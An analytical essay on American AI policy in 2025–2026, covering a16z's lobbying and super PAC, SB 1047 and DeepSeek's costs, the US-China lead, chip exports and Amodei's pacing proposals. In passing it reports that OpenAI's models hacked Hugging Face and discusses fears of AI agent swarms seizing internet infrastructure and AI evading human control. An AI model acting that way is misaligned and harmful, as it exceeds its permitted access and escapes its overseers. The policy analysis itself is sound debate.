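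In its papers, DeepSeek credits its success to engineering. Its base model, V3, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it with low-precision arithmetic, which saves computing power. To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a program could check. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Neither explanation depends on American safety rules, and American law did not stop American companies from using the same engineering.

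DeepSeek's costs are also awkward for a16z's account of SB 1047. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later put the extra training for R1 at $294,000. The bill's threshold of $100 million was about seventeen times the total. V3 was also far below the bill's other threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

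6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3 per cent of 10^26.

The $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run. It leaves out salaries, data, earlier experiments and failed runs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. So the figure does not show that a startup with $6 million could have built R1. But SB 1047 also counted only the computing power for training one model, so the comparison with its threshold is fair. An American company that had trained the same model in the same way would have had no duties under the bill. This weakens the claim that such a law would have handicapped an American DeepSeek, and supports Newsom's complaint that a cost threshold can miss capable models.

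### Open-weight models and Beijing's answers

R1 better supports a different version of the China argument. The Alliance pointed out that companies worldwide build on open-weight models because they are cheap, private and easy to adapt. If American law restricts such models, these companies will use Chinese ones, which answer sensitive questions in ways acceptable to the Chinese Communist Party. The group called AI models "carriers of the culture in which they originate". On this view, a safety rule could cost the United States influence even if American laboratories kept the best models.

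A16z has made the same case, and it has money at stake. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. The blurb for its 2026 interview, *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, said that America had "already lost the AI culture war to China" and that DeepSeek was running "inside every major US company and university lab".

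The trend is real, though that last claim goes too far. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, slightly more than the American share. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, said in 2025 that about 80 per cent of the startups he saw using open models were using Chinese ones. He later explained that only 20 to 30 per cent of startups used open models at all, so roughly a fifth of all the startups were using Chinese ones. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

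The censorship in Chinese models is also real. The Action Plan told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to study it, and in September 2025 the center reported that DeepSeek's models had repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The bias is in the weights, so it remains when a company runs the model on its own machines. But open weights let users change a model. Within a month of R1's release, Perplexity, an American AI company, had retrained it to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and published the result. Most users will not retrain a model, and a subtle slant is harder to detect than a refusal to answer.

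In its blurb, a16z blames the Biden administration for playing "Manhattan Project with closed models", but no American law restricted the release of open weights. Biden's Commerce Department studied the question and advised against restrictions in July 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed mostly because they sell access to them. A ban on releasing open weights might widen the lead Chinese developers have gained in open models, but regulation did not cause that lead, since American developers were free to compete.

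The safety objection to open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. Anyone can remove the safeguards by further training, and nobody can monitor how people use a copy on a private machine. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, answered with "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. They also rejected the comparison between open source and nuclear weapons.

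Marginal risk is the right thing to measure. It is small for an American model no better than the Chinese ones already online, and refusing to release that model would protect hardly anyone. But a model well ahead of everything public could pose a large marginal risk, and someone has to test it before release to find out, because the developer cannot recall it afterwards. A16z's own standard therefore seems to call for a rule on development, at least for the most capable open models.

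### The Action Plan and pre-emption

The administration published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and much of it resembled a16z's requests. The Action Plan told agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI, to encourage open-weight models, and to widen access to computing power for startups and academics. It also told them to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding, but added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Other parts fit accelerationism less well. The Action Plan called for research into interpretability because engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", contradicting what Andreessen had told the Senate in 2023.

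Agreement of this kind is poor evidence of influence, since Trump had called for lighter regulation before a16z submitted anything. The evidence of access is better. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, had been a partner at the firm until shortly before he took the job. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cited current and former aides who said that a16z was "regularly the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican congressional staff on AI. Those officials and staff usually called McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. Someone consulted that early can probably block or soften a proposal before the public hears of it, though the aides' account does not identify a decision that McCune changed.

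In September the White House asked the public for comments again, this time to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, with replies due by 27 October (OSTP, 2025). Officials had been warning about red tape for months, but the administration apparently still lacked a good list of the rules involved.

The firm's main goal was pre-emption, and Congress refused it twice. In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that both a16z and OpenAI supported the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again late in the year with the annual defence bill, but by 3 December Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that this attempt had also failed.

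Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal money. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, though, and a year later Congress has still not done so.

Perault's argument for pre-emption has some merit. Complying with fifty different sets of rules would cost developers more than complying with one, and a startup without a lawyer would suffer most. But this is a reason to make the rules uniform, which a strict federal law would do as well as a lax one. The moratorium would have blocked state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal ones. The frontier AI laws that states have passed are also fairly similar.

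### Which rules a16z would accept

A week after the order, the firm sent Congress its own proposals, as The Daily Upside noted in *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, dated 17 December 2025, accepts more regulation than the firm's earlier texts would suggest. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Providers would have to offer parental controls for teenagers and have procedures for users who talk of suicide. Developers of the more powerful base models would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers and what it is for.

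The firm also suggested that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". In 2023, Andreessen had called the fear of AI turning on people a category error. His firm's proposal would have the government measure one of the abilities AI would need to do that, which is a real concession on Premise 5.

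The roadmap's proposed disclosures resemble a product label and include nothing about safety tests or catastrophic risk. It has no requirement that developers hand over models for testing and no provision for delaying a release after a bad result. Congress would take the lead on all regulation of AI development, so California could probably no longer enforce SB 53's requirements that developers publish a risk framework and report incidents. The firm proposed no federal equivalent.

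The firm undercut the whole case for testing by writing that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" because it helps defenders as well as attackers. Just before that, it warned that AI could let many more groups attack critical infrastructure. Even if defenders as a whole keep pace with attackers, a hospital with old software may not, and a new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

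The roadmap never names China. It refers only to "the global AI race", which the United States must win.

### The super PAC and the 2026 elections

China was more prominent in the firm's election campaign. In August 2025, a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). In a press release that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, the group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* predicted that such claims would be used against "any and all AI regulation". The roadmap shows that a16z stopped short of opposing all AI regulation.

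By the end of March 2026 the super PAC had raised $75.5 million. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife had given $25 million together, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network, including affiliates, had raised more than $140 million. Counting donations to crypto groups, a16z and its founders put over $115 million into federal politics, making them the largest known donors of the midterms, according to a New York Times report summarized by Latin Times.

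The network's biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. The network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, while Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so a16z's side removed an opponent without gaining an ally.

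After that, both networks grew cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In South Carolina's Senate race, its Republican arm and an allied group that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) also lists a defeat for the network in Montana and a win in Florida, where it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First backed his opponent.

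These results are a weak test of what voters think about AI safety rules. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Voters' anger was mainly about data centres. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

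A super PAC can be effective even with a poor record if it frightens legislators. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argued that crypto's super PACs, the model for Brockman and a16z's, get much of their leverage in Congress from fear, and that their losses have weakened it. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

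## The 2026 dispute over whether the United States can afford to slow down

In June 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The China argument had lacked such a figure, and with one, others can ask how much of the lead a particular rule would use up.

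A year earlier Sacks had given the same warning but described a smaller American lead, of three to six months. Alper (2025), in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, quoted him as calling it "a very close race". The White House then explained that he meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. So by his own figures the American lead grew by about three months in the year when California's SB 53 became law, but his conclusion did not change. Both figures are rough and the law is light, so this does not prove that rules are harmless.

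In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed a coordinated slowdown. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports President Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins". According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks instead told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". He objected only to their asking the government for relief from antitrust law and for an approval process that he said would supersede product liability.

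This is hard to reconcile with his warning in June. If the lead is too short to risk, a voluntary slowdown by the leading companies endangers it as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Sacks could reply that a company can speed up again the day a Chinese rival gets close, while a regulator might take years to change course. That is a fair argument for rules that an agency can lift quickly. He may also have been calling the companies' bluff.

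Andreessen was less specific. The a16z Show's February episode, *Marc Andreessen* (2026), was advertised as discussing what is at stake if America loses the race. In Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), from June, he argued that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. Horowitz's statements that year were also about American strength in general. All the Andreessen interviews described here predate the September call for a slowdown, so none of them is a response to it.

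In January, Andreessen predicted a very small number of "God models" running in huge data centres, with far more small models below them, according to a translated transcript from Longport. If small models will do most of the world's work, having the best model for six months brings less commercial advantage than the word "race" implies. The lead could still matter a great deal in fields where only the best model is good enough, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

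### A lead to keep or a lead to spend

Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts Premises 1 and 2, that leadership in AI brings decisive power and that China is close and would misuse it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down, but by no more than the lead they hold. Unlike Sacks, who wants to keep the lead, he wants to give up some of it for safety.

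In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

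If Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is right, an American slowdown alone cannot give Amodei the year or two he wants. He needs a longer lead, an agreement with China, or both, and his plan includes export controls and an attempt at coordination with Beijing. Each of these aims makes the other harder to achieve. China's government dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

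Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) points out that the government could also stop a training run, which comes close to a licence to train. a16z opposes rules of this kind on development.

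Anthropic has its own interests in this dispute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Limits that preserve the companies' current ranking would benefit the leader. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it has little bearing on whether the rules would do the country too much harm.

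The industry also no longer splits into clear camps. Greg Brockman, who helped a16z launch its super PAC, joined Sam Altman on 30 November in calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, notes that their essay gave the government no role in enforcing these limits. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had dissented from the slowdown in September, according to Parekh.

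### How long the lead is

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, also put the lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. Analysts usually get such figures by counting the months until a Chinese model matches an American model's score on a set of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with an index built from many benchmarks and found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen.

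This method gives a real but imprecise measure of the lead. Developers can tune a model to do well on known tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. The method also compares only released models, and American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. The true lead may therefore be somewhat longer than the usual estimate, unless Chinese laboratories are holding back equally strong models.

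Bauschard objects to the idea of a single lead. A country can have the best models and still be behind in robotics, manufacturing or getting AI into factories and hospitals. By Wang's figures, for example, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. Better drone software is of limited use to a country that cannot build enough drones. Bauschard argues that the gaps that matter are specific ones that change what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the victim cannot detect. Premise 1 therefore needs an explanation of how a lead of months in models becomes lasting power. The most plausible one is that AI will speed up AI research itself and let the leader extend its lead.

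### Computing power and distillation

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, and says the gap is widening. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They can use more than that, because they also rent computing power abroad and buy smuggled chips. But China cannot easily close the gap with chips made at home. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's output is also small. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* puts Huawei's reported 2026 output of its latest AI chip at less than 1 per cent of American-designed production, after adjusting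 for quality.

The calculation in the first section assumed that China advances as fast as the United States would without rules. If China instead advances at a fraction c of that pace, and rules cut the American pace by a fraction d, China gains c − (1 − d) months of progress on the United States each month. If the United States starts six months ahead and rules slow it by 20 per cent, China catches up in 30 months if c is 1, in 60 months if c is 0.9, and never if c is 0.8 or less.

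Chinese laboratories seem to have advanced about as fast as American ones (c close to 1), which is a problem for arguments that rely on the computing gap. If they had been advancing much more slowly, their lag would have grown steadily since 2023. They kept up with far less computing power, partly through clever engineering and partly by learning from American models.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers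 it the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, Premise 4, that American safety rules do not slow Chinese developers, is doubtful. Hyams argues that Chinese companies advance mainly at the pace of American ones and concludes, "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down." He slightly overstates the case, because a Chinese company could still shrink the lead during an American slowdown by copying its way close to the frontier. To get ahead, though, it would have to make the next advances itself.

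The effect of a delay also depends on the kind of rule. Nobody outside the company can distil a model before its release, so a rule that holds a model back for two months of testing makes distillers wait two months too. Amodei's waiting period restricts how the developer uses the model in its own research but leaves the model on sale. A Chinese laboratory could distil it, or use it for research, while the American developer waited. On this point the accelerationists have a better case against Amodei's proposal than against SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

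### China's own rules

Chinese developers have worked under binding rules for longer than American developers have. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has usually had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for testing the chatbot with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Hyams also cites restrictions on deepfakes, rules to protect children, and a court ruling that companies cannot replace workers with AI. DeepSeek built R1 while the chatbot rules were in force.

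China's experience counts against the view that any duty to test before release cripples an industry, but it provides little evidence about the effect of expensive tests, because these rules mainly concern content. The authorities want to know whether a chatbot will criticize the Communist Party, and checking that costs much less than finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The chatbot rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train what it likes. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules.

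The content of China's rules may be changing. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Those standards would presumably cover training. If Beijing enforces them, Chinese developers will bear some of the burden that, in the China argument, falls only on Americans. So far this is a plan, and the motive is partly political. Hyams reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for more control because AI threatens the party's rule, but a party with that worry also has reason to fear AI systems that nobody controls.

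### What a delay would cost

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a test case, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The group also modelled the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying out and the 60- to 90-day period that Amodei wants in law. The table compares the group's median estimates with a lead of six to nine months.

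| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | About 1% |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 5–8% |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 10–15% |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 22–33% |
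| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 39–83% |

The first row makes Sacks's warning look exaggerated because it describes only one company's choice. If Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google carry on, the American frontier is hardly delayed. A national rule would hold back all of them at once, and the last two rows show that a strict one could use up much of the lead. The shares assume that China loses no time. The estimates are very uncertain. For the longer waiting period, Lifland generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

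So Premise 3, that safety rules slow American developers appreciably, is true of only some rules. The duties in SB 53 probably don't reduce the American lead measurably. Requiring developers to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next would give up a significant part of that lead, and supporters of the wait should acknowledge this.

AI that speeds up AI research could make even short delays set a country back further. If it made American progress five times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, and a one-week delay would lose five weeks' worth. If China reached the same point soon afterwards, those weeks could decide who was ahead. This is the best argument for protecting every month of the lead. But faster progress would also give developers and governments less time to notice that something had gone wrong, so each week of testing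 would matter more too.

### If nobody controls the result

The main objection to racing is that the winner may not control what it has built. Hyams calls accelerationism, not a rival nation, the true threat. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. He accuses Amodei of forgetting this risk when discussing China. The charge is a little unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects would run the same risk. The charge applies better to Sacks and Trump. Bauschard also cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage.

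Suppose, for illustration, that a safety rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 5 points. The rule is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than two and a half times as bad as the Chinese lead, as human extinction plainly would be. An opponent of the rule therefore has to argue that it would barely reduce the danger, or that the danger is tiny to begin with.

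Accelerationists mostly argue that the danger is tiny. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". This position is harder to maintain after the Hugging Face hack, because some of what the critics feared has now happened on a small scale. The accelerationists' better argument is that China would build the same systems anyway. That argument has force if American restraint means giving up the lead, but much less if the United States slows down by a few weeks and stays ahead.

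Sacks proposes product liability instead of an approval process. If the threat of lawsuits makes developers more careful, it will also slow them down, so he too accepts some delay for the sake of safety. A catastrophe may also cause more harm than any company can pay for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

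Lifland and his colleagues think that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. Like Sacks, they doubt that the American lead is long enough for the safety work people want. But they would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China, which neither Sacks nor Amodei would welcome. They would resume research only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a limit on new data-centre capacity as the first subject for a deal, which has the advantage that large data centres are hard to hide. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than a limit but shows that the two governments can discuss the subject.

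### Selling chips to China

If computing power is the largest American advantage, anyone who thinks the lead is thin should worry about selling advanced chips to China, but Sacks has been relaxed about it. In June 2025, at the event where he put China three to six months behind, he also played down the need to regulate American chips that smugglers might divert, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*. The administration later allowed limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Lawfare reported that Sacks, the White House AI czar, criticized a bill from members of Congress that would let them oversee such exports as they oversee arms sales.

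Hyams takes this as proof that the fear of China is insincere. But Sacks has argued that selling China chips below the top grade keeps its developers dependent on American technology and denies Huawei the customers it needs to improve. Beijing seems to take that possibility seriously, because it has restricted imports of Nvidia's chips to make its companies buy Chinese ones.

But keeping China dependent on Nvidia would take a long time to benefit the United States, and the case against safety rules depends on the contest being short. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to approach the leading American ones. If AI will decide the balance of power within a few years, Huawei's market share in the 2030s matters little, and each chip sold now helps a Chinese laboratory that is short of them. If the contest will last for decades, dependence on Nvidia has time to help the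 United States, but a few months of safety testing cannot decide the outcome. Sacks could resolve this conflict only by showing that the chips sold are too few or too weak to matter.

Andreessen's view is less clear. According to Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of his January interview and a weak source, he said that export controls partly worked but spurred China to build its own industry. This does not establish whether he would support selling to China.

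Amodei is more consistent on this point. He wants Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and he backs three bills to tighten the controls. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that a planned amendment to the Senate's defence bill includes all three. Amodei's reasoning, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese rivals ran short of chips.
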